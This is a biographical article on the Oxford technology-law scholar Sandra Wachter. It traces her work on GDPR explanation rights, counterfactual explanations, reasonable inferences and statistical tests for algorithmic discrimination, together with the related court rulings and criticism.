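# Sandra Wachter: the career of a legal scholar of technology regulation

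## Legal training in Vienna and first policy posts, to 2016

Sandra Wachter is an Austrian-trained lawyer and Professor of Technology and Regulation at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute (OII). She studies what the law requires of software that makes decisions about people, and works with colleagues to turn those requirements into tests and tools. Large companies including Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon have taken up some of these tools, according to the official page of her research group, the OII's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies*.

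### The institute, the law and the machines

Oxford founded the OII in 2001, with a large donation from Stephanie Shirley's foundation, to study the social, economic and political effects of digital technology. Wachter was a student there before she joined the staff.

Most of her work involves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. An organisation that uses personal data needs one of the legal grounds in the GDPR, such as consent or a contract, and must tell people what it is doing with their data. People can ask for a copy of their data, demand corrections and in some cases insist on deletion. Regulators can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules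 deal mostly with the data an organisation gathers and holds, and much less with how it then treats people based on what it learns from that data, though one article restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects.

An automated decision, in this sense, is a decision that software makes about a person, such as refusing a loan, without meaningful human involvement. "Meaningful" is difficult to define, because a clerk who clicks "confirm" on every refusal is involved in the process without exercising any judgement.

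Many systems that make such decisions are black boxes, meaning that outsiders can see the inputs and outputs but not the reasoning in between. Sometimes the cause is technical, because a machine-learning system derives its rules from past examples, and those rules may consist of thousands of numerical weights that mean little even to the engineers who built it. In other cases the rules are simple enough, but the company keeps them secret to protect its intellectual property or to stop applicants from gaming the system. The University of Oxford's *Addressing the legal and ethical impacts of AI*, a profile of Wachter, includes her example of a lender whose software is more likely to reject people who type only in lower-case letters or scroll through the application form too quickly. An applicant rejected this way would never guess the reason and could hardly contest it.

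### Law in Vienna and the Ministry of Health

Wachter studied law at the University of Vienna. She credits her grandmother, one of the first women to attend the city's Technical University, with showing her that technology was not reserved for men. Wachter herself came to technology through law. In *Discriminating algorithms*, an interview for the University of Vienna's magazine (Herzog, 2022), she said she saw herself perhaps as the one who builds "a firewall" to keep technology useful to society, rather than as someone who creates it.

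Wachter completed her master's in law in 2009 and became legal counsel in the Austrian Federal Ministry of Health, where she worked while starting a doctorate. The OII and Gresham College's *Professor Sandra Wachter* both confirm the ministry post but give no dates, so the timing given here comes from less official biographies.

Some of her early research was also medical. O'Reilly's *Sandra Wachter* (2019), a conference biography, mentions work on genetic testing and on interventions in the genome under the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty. It is unclear whether she did this work for the ministry or at the university. The treaty allows tests that predict genetic disease only for health purposes or for research linked to health, and it forbids discrimination against people because of their genetic heritage. An employer therefore may not screen applicants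 for an illness they do not yet have. Wachter would meet the same legal problem again in software, where someone else makes a prediction about a person from data that the person cannot read, and then acts on it.

### The doctorate: democracy and mass surveillance

Wachter's doctorate, also at the University of Vienna, dealt with state surveillance. According to STM's *Sandra Wachter*, a speaker biography from an association of scientific publishers, she explored the concept of democracy in the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. She then tested whether that concept is compatible with methods of mass surveillance such as the EU's Data Retention Directive. The University of Oxford describes the doctorate as one in "technology, intellectual property, and democracy". STM's description is probably the better guide to her research question, because Oxford's reads like a list of fields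 and STM's dates from her time as a postdoctoral researcher, when the thesis was recent.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, hears complaints against the states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty of 1950. Under the Convention, a state may interfere with someone's private life only if the interference has a basis in law, pursues an accepted aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The Convention does not define democracy, so judges ruling on a phone tap need some idea of what a democratic society is and what it can tolerate.

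Their answers do not all support the same conclusion. In *Handyside* (1976), a case about a book for schoolchildren, the court tied democracy to pluralism, tolerance and broadmindedness. A lawyer could cite *Klass* (1978), a case about secret surveillance in Germany, for either side of Wachter's question. The court warned that a state could destroy democracy on the pretext of defending it, but upheld the German law because it found the safeguards against abuse good enough.

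The Data Retention Directive made the question harder because it covered everybody. An EU directive requires member states to pass national laws that achieve a given result. The EU adopted this one in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It obliged telephone and internet companies to store records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, so that the authorities could use them to investigate and prosecute serious crime. The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long, with what kind of device and, for mobile phones, from where, but not what anyone said or wrote. *Klass* had concerned the interception of particular people's post and calls on the basis of suspicion, whereas the directive required companies to keep everyone's records in case some proved useful.

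Resistance came from several countries at once. The legal scholar Rudolf Streinz recounts in *Datenspeicherung auf Vorrat* how the German Constitutional Court dealt with Germany's version of the law without asking the EU's top court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, to review the directive itself. When Germany then failed to agree on a replacement, the European Commission sued the country. The Irish High Court and the Austrian Constitutional Court, hearing challenges to their own national laws, did ask the Court of Justice whether the directive respected fundamental rights. The Austrian court made its request in 2012, when Wachter was probably already working on her doctorate in Vienna.

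On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice declared the directive invalid. It accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that stored records could help, but it objected to the absence of limits. The directive applied to people with no link to any crime, and made no exception even for those whose communications are subject to professional secrecy. It set no objective conditions for access by the authorities and did not require a court or other independent body to approve access beforehand. The storage period did not depend on how useful each kind of record was, and the data security rules were too weak. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had also found the directive incompatible with fundamental rights, but the court rejected the adviser's proposal to leave it in force for a time while the EU repaired it.

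Whichever date is used for Wachter's doctorate, she finished it after the judgment, but the judgment settled only part of her question. It left open whether a more careful scheme could be compatible with a democratic society. The Luxembourg court relied on the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and did not work out what democracy requires. It ruled that this directive went too far, but not that a state could never order companies to store such records, and the national laws did not fall automatically with the directive. EMR's *Vorratsdatenspeicherung in der EU* (2014), a commentary from a German institute for media law, treated the judgment as a provisional end and expected the argument to continue in the member states.

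In *The Democratic Impact of Strengthening European Fundamental Rights in the Digital Age*, Seubert and Becker argue that the constitutional protection of privacy matters to more than the individual. People who expect a record of every contact may hesitate to call a journalist or join a protest, and a democracy needs them to do both. Wachter still holds a similar view. She told Herzog that technology can strengthen democracy, work against it or even destroy it, and she compared tips for protecting oneself online to advice on wearing a hat or scarf in a street full of cameras. She said that someone who has to hide in that way is not free.

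The judgment also contains an early version of the problem behind much of her later research. The companies stored no message content, but the court found that the records, taken together, allow very precise conclusions about a person's habits, movements and social relationships. Repeated calls to an oncology clinic, for example, can suggest that the caller has cancer. Lawyers and computer scientists call such a conclusion an inference, meaning information about a person that a system derives from data and that the person did not supply. Wachter would later ask what rights people have over the inferences companies draw about them, an area where the law turned out to offer less protection.

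### The Oxford master's degree

While working on her doctorate, Wachter took a Master of Science at the OII. According to STM, her master's thesis looked at the tensions between freedom of speech and the right to privacy on social networks.

European human rights law protects both privacy and freedom of expression and ranks neither above the other, so courts have to weigh them case by case. The European Court of Human Rights explained how to do this in *Von Hannover (No. 2)* in 2012, after German magazines had printed holiday photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco. Judges should consider whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is, their past behaviour towards the press, the publication's content and consequences, and how the photographer got the picture.

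These criteria suit a dispute between a celebrity and a magazine. They are harder to apply to a social network, where the person who posts a photograph may be a friend or former partner of its subject, the subject may be unknown to the public, and no editor reviews the photograph before it appears. The company that runs the network decides whether to leave it up, and human rights treaties bind states directly but companies only through national law. Wachter's doctorate had dealt with data retention, in which the state orders companies to watch people, and constitutional courts have long experience of restraining the state. On a social network, the company sets the terms itself. Most of Wachter's later work concerns this kind of private power, held by lenders, employers, insurers and platforms.

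### The Royal Academy of Engineering and the road to 2016

Wachter's next known employer was the Royal Academy of Engineering in London, the United Kingdom's national engineering academy. She worked there on connectivity, AI and autonomous systems (machines, such as driverless cars, that act without constant human control).

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Connecting data* (2015), produced with the Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives an idea of the setting. It drew on seven workshops with industries from insurance to aerospace and examined how Britain could make more money from data. The acknowledgements do not mention Wachter, so the report is evidence of the Academy's outlook and not of hers. It took an engineer's view, recommending trials of markets in which firms could trade engineering data and covering privacy and security in a chapter on overcoming "the key barriers".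 It also raised the possibility of making software producers more liable for their products in certain situations, which is closer to a lawyer's concerns. Wachter has since disputed the idea that law is a barrier, telling the University of Oxford that "ethics and law inspires innovation, rather than hindering it".

By the summer of 2016 Wachter was again attached to a Viennese university. QEPrize's *How will robots change the world?*, a notice for Britain's first Robotics Week, announced a panel at the Academy on 29 June titled "Robots: faithful servant or existential threat?" The speakers included "Dr Sandra Watcher" (a misspelling of Wachter), a postdoctoral researcher on the legal and ethical aspects of innovation at the University of Natural Resources and Life Sciences, Vienna. Some biographies say she returned to the University of Vienna at this point, but the notice is better evidence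 because it dates from the time.

Sources disagree about when Wachter finished her doctorate. The Humboldt Foundation's *Sandra Wachter*, the official biography for a German research award she won in 2025, gives 2016 and lists the Alan Turing Institute in London as her next post. Other accounts give 2015 and place the Royal Academy of Engineering and the second Viennese post between the doctorate and the Turing. The foundation is the more authoritative source, and its short biography may leave out brief jobs. But she already appears as "Dr" in the Robotics Week notice in June 2016. If she earned the degree that year and only then went to the Academy, she would have had to finish a doctorate, work in London and take up a post in Vienna within six months. More likely, she was at the Academy before the university formally awarded the degree, or she finished the thesis in 2015 and received the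 title in 2016. Either way, she became a research fellow at the Turing Institute before the end of 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR.

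## The Turing fellowship and the right to explanation, 2016 to 2018

Wachter's new employer, the Alan Turing Institute, is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science. In 2017 she returned to the OII as a postdoctoral researcher in data ethics and kept her Turing fellowship. STM also lists her as a member of the Digital Ethics Lab, an OII group under the philosopher Luciano Floridi, with interests that ran from liability for surgical robots to privacy in connected cars. She became known for two 2017 papers, written with co-authors, on the narrower question of what a company owes to someone its software has turned down.

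Brent Mittelstadt, a specialist in data ethics, worked on both papers. He was lead author of a 2016 survey of the ethical problems that algorithms raise, and at the time he held posts at the Turing Institute, University College London and the OII. Chris Russell, a computer scientist at the Turing Institute and the University of Surrey, joined for the second paper. He had worked on methods for making machine-learning systems fair, and he later worked at Amazon Web Services. Roughly, Wachter works out what the law requires, Mittelstadt asks what purpose a safeguard should serve, and Russell finds a way to compute it. Mittelstadt and Russell are now professors at Oxford.

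### The case against a right to explanation

In 2016 two other Oxford researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, meaning that people could ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. Journalists, members of parliament and regulators made similar claims. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that this was a misreading. They finished a first version in December 2016 and put it online the next month, more than a year before the GDPR applied.

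Wachter and her colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two things a company might explain. One is how a system works in general, such as what kinds of data a lender's credit-scoring software considers and what the score is for. The other is a specific decision, such as why an applicant got her score, including which of her data counted and how heavily. A company can explain the system at any time, but it can explain a specific decision only after the decision is made. The public debate was about this second kind of explanation, so the researchers searched the GDPR for a binding rule that required it.

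They began with Article 22, the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Where the article permits such decisions under a contract or with consent, it entitles people to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the outcome. It does not mention an explanation, a word that appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which adds "an explanation of the decision reached" to almost the same list. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but cannot create obligations. The drafting history made the omission look deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the article. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted it in the recital, and the final text followed the Council.

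Articles 13 and 14 require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Companies must provide this information when they collect the data, or within a month if they got the data from someone else. Wachter and her co-authors concluded that the duty could only cover how the system works in general, since the decision normally comes later.

Article 15 was harder for them to interpret because it lets people request the same information at any time, including after a decision. The authors pointed out that its wording matches Articles 13 and 14 and refers to the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, which concern the future. They admitted that the wording was not conclusive, so they turned to precedent. The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, had already given people access to the "logic involved". Member states had mostly treated this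 as a right to a general description, which companies could limit further by claiming trade secrets. The authors therefore found only what they called a "right to be informed".

They added that even a real right to explanation would help few people if it followed the limits of Article 22, because the article covers only serious decisions and a company might escape it by giving an employee a token role. They warned that the GDPR might prove "toothless" and recommended changes to strengthen it.

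### The replies

The best-known reply was *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* by Selbst and Powles, who had shown Wachter a draft. They called her paper an overreaction to Goodman and Flaxman. In their view, Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, because information about a system's logic is an explanation. They argued that the information must be "meaningful" to the person concerned, who probably has no technical training, and that the test should be whether it lets her do something, such as tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. They thought rigid distinctions between explaining a system and explaining a decision, or between explanations given before and after a decision, missed the point.

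Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé, writing in the same journal, proposed a right to "legibility", meaning information that is both available and understandable. They read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22, and argued that the rules should still cover decisions in which a human plays only a nominal role. Contributors to Oxford Law Blogs (2018) also favoured a right to explanation, but thought that all sides had neglected companies' broader duty to be able to show that they comply with the GDPR.

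Much of this disagreement was about how to read a statute. The drafting history supported Wachter and her co-authors, and Selbst and Powles could not easily explain it away. Their critics had the stronger argument about the statute's purpose, because a right to contest a decision is little use to someone who cannot find out the reasons for it. EU judges usually give purpose a lot of weight.

### The 2025 ruling

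The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered the question eight years later, in a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result, it told her little, and what it did tell her suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city authority enforcing that decision held that the company had already disclosed enough. The customer sued again, and the Vienna administrative court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information" required.

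In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision-making mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. The judges relied mainly on the article's purpose, since people cannot properly use their right to express their view and contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. They also cited Recital 71.

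The judgment contradicts the central claim of the 2017 paper. Wachter and her co-authors had allowed that later case law might establish a right to explanation, and accepted that recitals can clear up ambiguities in the articles, which is more or less how the court used Recital 71. But they had looked closely at Article 15 and concluded that it did not cover specific decisions, and the court decided that it did. Loredan (2026) writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design* that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right, which seems more cautious than necessary given how plainly the court put it.

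The paper's warning about the right's narrow scope has held up better. The ruling concerns decisions within Article 22, so decisions in which a human plays a real part are still excluded. The court had, however, widened the article in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise the agency could have said that it only supplied a number, and the lender could have said that a human made the decision.

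The court also held that companies need not hand over the algorithm, and that a complex formula alone would not count as an explanation because most people could not understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

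Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), the court's adviser in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, cited the paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi among many others, but followed Selbst and Powles in reading "meaningful" functionally. He proposed that people should be able to verify that the stated method really led to the result. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, pointed out in a commentary that such proof might be hard to combine with a short, simple explanation. The judges did not adopt his stricter test. A later commentary, *Dun & Bradstreet*, on the website of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, describes the outcome as a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because they get no in-depth technical information and face a burdensome procedure over secrets. That seems too gloomy for someone like the Viennese customer, who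 mostly needs to know what counted against her, but it is a fairer complaint for anyone who suspects that the company's account is false.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes an explicit right to explanation. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain decisions to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It covers uses that the act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. Legislators had declined to include an explicit right in the GDPR, but its inclusion in the AI Act does not prove that the GDPR lacked one, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, therefore concludes that the 2025 ruling narrows the role of Article 86, which matters mainly for explaining the part an AI system played. He sees little difference in scope between the two laws.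 However, Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it may also help people when a human approved their refusal, which would fill part of the gap that Wachter and her co-authors identified.

### Counterfactual explanations

The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data "would have led to a different result". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), though the court did not cite them. Radtke expects such explanations to become useful to companies well beyond this case.

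A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in a person's data that would have produced a different decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. This doesn't reveal how the software works, so the company can keep that secret and the applicant doesn't need to understand it.

The method reverses the way engineers train a model. In training, a program holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's internal weights until the outputs are right. To find a counterfactual, it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data until the output changes. It looks for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

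λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wants. The first part of the sum penalizes missing the desired output, and the second, d, penalizes moving away from her real data. The number λ sets how much the first penalty counts. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck on a mediocre answer. It keeps the best result, and the others can serve as alternative explanations.

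The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. A change of 1 is trivial for an income in pounds and enormous for a grade average. The authors suggest taking the change in each variable, dividing it by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD measures how far people in the data typically are from the median, and a few extreme cases hardly affect it. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them first, tends to produce answers that change only one or two variables and so are easier to understand.

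In an invented example, the MAD is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for existing debt, and the applicant could get the loan either by earning £15,000 more or by owing £8,000 less. The income change has a distance of 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5, and the debt change has a distance of 8,000 / 4,000 = 2. Given only these two options, the method would select the income change, even if she would find it much easier to pay off the debt.

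Wachter and her colleagues tried the method on two datasets, each with a small neural network. The first network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their score in the LSAT entrance exam and their race. The researchers looked for the changes that would make each student's prediction exactly average. A simple squared distance gave absurd answers. One student would have needed a grade average of minus 1.6 and another 8.4, and race took fractional and negative values. The researchers then allowed race only its two real values and switched to the MAD measure. Grade averages now stayed the same, and the answers became readable. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the score had been 33.5 and he or she "were 'white'".

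That answer showed that the model was biased, because its prediction depended on the student's race. Wachter and her co-authors warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. They thought large-scale statistics were a better way to find systematic discrimination, and Wachter later took up that approach.

The second dataset concerned diabetes risk among women descended from the Pima, a Native American people. The network used eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and the authors asked what changes to these would give each woman a risk score of 0.5. In a typical answer, a woman would score 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test were 154.3.

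### Aims, limits and uptake

Wachter and her co-authors wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change something to get a better result next time. The loan applicant, for example, learns that her income was decisive. If the lender recorded £30,000 but she earns £45,000, she can object. If the figure is right, she knows what income to aim for. They found that the GDPR gave little support for any of these aims. They proposed that companies should give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where a human was also involved. Their proposal therefore did not depend on whether the GDPR created a right to explanation.

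One problem is that a decision usually has many valid counterfactuals. Whoever chooses among them decides what the applicant is told, and a company could pick the one least likely to embarrass it. Wachter and her co-authors recommended offering several, but left open how to choose them. The advice may also be useless, since nobody can change their race or lower their age, and a patient cannot directly set her insulin level. The method also treats variables as independent, whereas someone who changes jobs to earn more may also have to move house. Wachter's team acknowledged this limitation and argued that accurate models of cause and effect would be very hard to build and explain.

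Selbst returned to the subject in 2020 in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, written with Solon Barocas and Manish Raghavan. They objected that a change in a variable may not correspond to any clear action, and that the spread of values in a dataset reveals little about how hard each change is for a real person. The second objection applies directly to the MAD measure, as the loan example shows. They also noted that the lender may have changed its model by the time the applicant comes back. These objections mostly weaken the third aim, because a counterfactual can still help someone understand or contest a decision when she cannot act on it.

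Companies adopted the idea quickly. The Oxford Internet Institute, Wachter's employer, names Google, Accenture, IBM, Microsoft, Arthur and Vodafone as users, but does not specify what each company does with the method. Google's use is the easiest to check. In 2018 it added the What-If Tool to TensorBoard, its free software for inspecting machine-learning models. A developer can select one case and see the most similar case in the data that got a different result. This is related to the 2017 method but simpler, because the tool finds a real example instead of computing a new one. The tool is meant for people who build models, and using it does not require a bank to tell a rejected applicant anything.

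Wachter won an AI ethics award in 2017 from CognitionX, a London company that ran an AI festival. In 2018 she won an O²RB Excellence in Impact Award, which recognises social science with effects outside universities.

The Humboldt Foundation goes further and calls Wachter "one of the founders of the research field of explainable AI". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the 2017 paper itself describes earlier work in the field. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, whose developers were already working on explanations of its advice in the 1970s. They also discuss David Martens and Foster Provost, who had explained why software classed a web page as "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the result. This was a counterfactual explanation, though Martens and Provost didn't call it that, and their method worked only for documents.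 Wachter and her colleagues also note that computer scientists already used almost the same calculation to make image-recognition systems mislabel pictures, by looking for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label.

The three authors added a general method for ordinary personal data and argued that it could give people what the law did not seem to guarantee them. Wachter can fairly be called a founder of the legal side of explainable AI, along with Mittelstadt and the scholars who argued with them.

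## Building a research programme at Oxford, 2019 to 2022

An explanation of an automated decision can show a rejected applicant what counted against her, but not whether it should have counted. After the Oxford Internet Institute made Wachter an associate professor in 2019, most of her research dealt with what companies should be allowed to infer about people and when their software discriminates.

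### The GET programme and its funders

Wachter founded the Governance of Emerging Technologies (GET) programme in the same year and coordinates it with Mittelstadt and Russell. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New research to explore governance of emerging technologies* (2019), it began with four projects: one on explanations of black-box decisions, two on inferences and one on ethical audits of automated decisions. The programme examines what the law requires, what is ethically desirable and what is technically feasible, which roughly matches the three coordinators' specialisms. Wachter told the University of Oxford that lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists tend to talk only among themselves. The OII first planned to run the programme until 2022, but its project page now gives an end date of December 2024.

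The launch announcement named five funders: the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the Miami Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, and the EPSRC, which distributes public money for engineering research. Wachter's profile at the Oxford Internet Institute lists DeepMind, Google's AI company, among the recent funders of her work, but the announcement did not mention it.

That money had already attracted criticism. In *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, a *New Statesman* investigation, Williams (2019) reported that DeepMind was funding a project on explainable algorithms that Wachter had led since January 2018. Williams found two later papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt on algorithmic accountability that did not acknowledge the funding. Other academics told him disclosure would be normal. The OII replied that outside money did not compromise its research, and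 that the pair's recent papers acknowledged DeepMind while calling for stricter regulation.

Williams also reported that Google gave Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi a grant after they published their 2017 paper against a right to explanation. That order makes it unlikely that the grant shaped the paper, which in any case recommended strengthening the law. Criticism of the missing acknowledgements is fairer, because readers need to know about funding to judge whether it matters. Wachter's next major proposal would have put new duties on companies like Google.

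### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) noted in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* that Facebook may be able to infer a user's sexual orientation, race, political opinions or even an imminent suicide attempt. The user never supplied this information. She can correct a wrong date of birth, but it is much less clear that she can correct an inference that she is prone to depression.

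Wachter and Mittelstadt called inferences "economy class" personal data, because the GDPR's rights to see, correct, delete and move data are all weaker for them. They traced the problem to the EU's Court of Justice. In *YS* (2014), immigrants applying for residence permits wanted to read the legal analysis in their files. The court let them see the facts about themselves but held that the analysis was not personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to fix wrong answers. In the court's view, data protection law is for checking the information that goes into a decision, and other laws must deal with the quality of the judgement.

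Often no other law restricts how a company makes decisions about people. A private lender can refuse someone for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory, so an applicant who contests the refusal can't point to a rule the lender broke. A company can also build a profile from anonymous data or other people's data, over which she has no rights, and then apply it to her.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage reputation, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before using such inferences on a large scale, a company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are reliable. A lender that marks down people who type only in lower-case letters, for example, would have to defend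 using typing style as evidence, explain its relevance to repaying a loan, and show that its predictions are reliable. The duty would apply even where a human makes the final decision, which would avoid the loophole in Article 22 of the GDPR.

Afterwards, the applicant could challenge the inference itself. If the lender wrongly concluded that she rents her home, she could prove that she owns it. She couldn't disprove a prediction that she will default within five years, but she could argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete and supply more. The lender would not have to change its mind.

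The idea had a precedent in German credit scoring law. From 2010, a statute that has since been replaced required scorers to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred them from basing a score on someone's address alone.

Companies could object that the right would expose trade secrets and restrict their freedom to do business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. They could also claim a right to form opinions about their customers. Wachter and Mittelstadt accepted that courts would have to balance these interests. In Research Live's *Sandra Wachter in seven* (2019), Wachter said that she cannot control what another person thinks of her, but that algorithms making decisions are different. This distinction works well against a bank's objection, but less obviously against one from a search engine or a newspaper, whose business is closer to speech.

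A more practical difficulty is who decides what is reasonable. Wachter and Mittelstadt did not want companies to judge this alone and suggested outside review, but left the details open. Without a strong reviewer, a company could write a plausible justification, listen to complaints and change nothing. The right would also need new legislation or for the Court of Justice to change its approach. The court's 2025 ruling on explanations helps people find out how a company reached a score, but does not require the score to be reasonable.

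The Privacy Law Scholars Conference gave Wachter an award for the paper in 2019. The University of Oxford's *Towards better governance of emerging technologies* reports that legal commentaries and policy proposals have cited the right.

### Why fairness cannot be automated

An unreasonable inference harms one person at a time, whereas discrimination law compares groups. Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Software can discriminate indirectly even without data on an applicant's sex.

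Computer scientists have invented many statistical measures to detect discrimination by automated systems. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) compared these measures with European case law and concluded that no single measure could settle whether a system discriminates. Judges decide in each case whom to compare, how large a gap between groups is too large, what evidence to admit and whether the gap is justified. They often rely on common sense instead of statistics. The paper described this flexibility as a strength and warned that a company that builds its own threshold into software takes over a decision that belongs to the courts.

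They also thought that judges needed better statistics, because people rarely notice discrimination by software. Someone whose CV a program filters out may never learn that it did, let alone that it filters out women more often than men.

Some of the courts' tests for discrimination work badly for minorities. In early sex discrimination cases, judges asked whether women made up most of the disadvantaged group, which is sensible when women are about half the population. Wachter and her colleagues imagined a company with 100 white and 10 black employees that disadvantages all 10 black employees. The company could pass this test by also disadvantaging just 10 white employees, because black employees would no longer be a majority of those disadvantaged.

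Wachter became a visiting professor at Harvard Law School in spring 2020. That April she presented the research in an online talk for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The center lists her as a faculty associate.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and her co-authors recommended a measure called conditional demographic disparity (CDD), which shows whether a group is over-represented among those refused, after allowing for a stated legitimate factor. They took the underlying test from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders, and argued that it suited European law.

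In an invented example, a university has two departments. Department A admits half its applicants and department B admits a fifth. Most men apply to A and most women to B.

| | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of admitted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| Department B | 20 | 80 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
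| University | 100 | 100 | 44 | 26 | 37% | 57% |

Across the university, women are 57 per cent of those rejected and only 37 per cent of those admitted, a disparity of about 20 percentage points. Within each department the two shares are identical. To get a single figure, one subtracts women's share of the admitted (A) from their share of the rejected (D) in each department, and averages the results according to the number of applicants (n):

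CDD = Σ nᵢ(Dᵢ − Aᵢ) / Σ nᵢ = (100 × 0 + 100 × 0) / 200 = 0

Something similar happened at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. It admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Wachter and her colleagues reanalysed published figures for six departments. After they adjusted for department, women had a slight advantage, making up 42 per cent of those admitted and 40 per cent of those rejected.

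A CDD of zero clears the university only if "department" is a legitimate factor. It may be legitimate if women prefer a subject with few places. But if the university gives fewer places to subjects because women choose them, allowing for department hides the discrimination. The CDD is zero in both cases, so deciding whether the factor is legitimate requires a legal judgement. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store had excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme, and most part-timers were women. Comparing part-timers only with other part-timers would have shown little disparity, but the Court of Justice treated the exclusion as possible sex discrimination that the store had to justify.

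For this reason Wachter and her co-authors offered CDD as evidence for courts, regulators and companies, and left judges to decide which factors to use and how large a gap is acceptable. They wrote that CDD "cannot assess whether illegal disparity has occurred".

### Bias tests and Amazon

According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a follow-up paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell found that 13 of 20 widely used bias tests fall short of what EU non-discrimination law requires. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* calls a test "bias preserving" if a system that copied past decisions perfectly would always pass it. Suppose a lender used to approve 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women with the same finances. Software that reproduces those decisions exactly makes no errors for either sex, so it passes any test that compares error rates. Wachter and her co-authors argued that the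 law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to prevent new discrimination, and they preferred "bias transforming" tests, which require the user to decide which disparities are acceptable.

The paper's legal conclusion is milder than the OII's summary. It found that a company using a bias-preserving test for decisions about people may have to justify the resulting disparity, not that such tests are illegal. These tests make sense when the past data are trustworthy, as with biopsy results that show whether a patient had cancer.

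Amazon added CDD to SageMaker Clarify, a tool that developers use to check their data and models for bias. The Humboldt Foundation compares the measure to an alarm system. *Bias Preservation* lists Russell's affiliation as Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, so Amazon's adoption is weaker evidence of outside approval than it first appears. It is unclear what part, if any, he played in the adoption. The OII reports that IBM has also adopted CDD, but it does not describe how IBM uses it.

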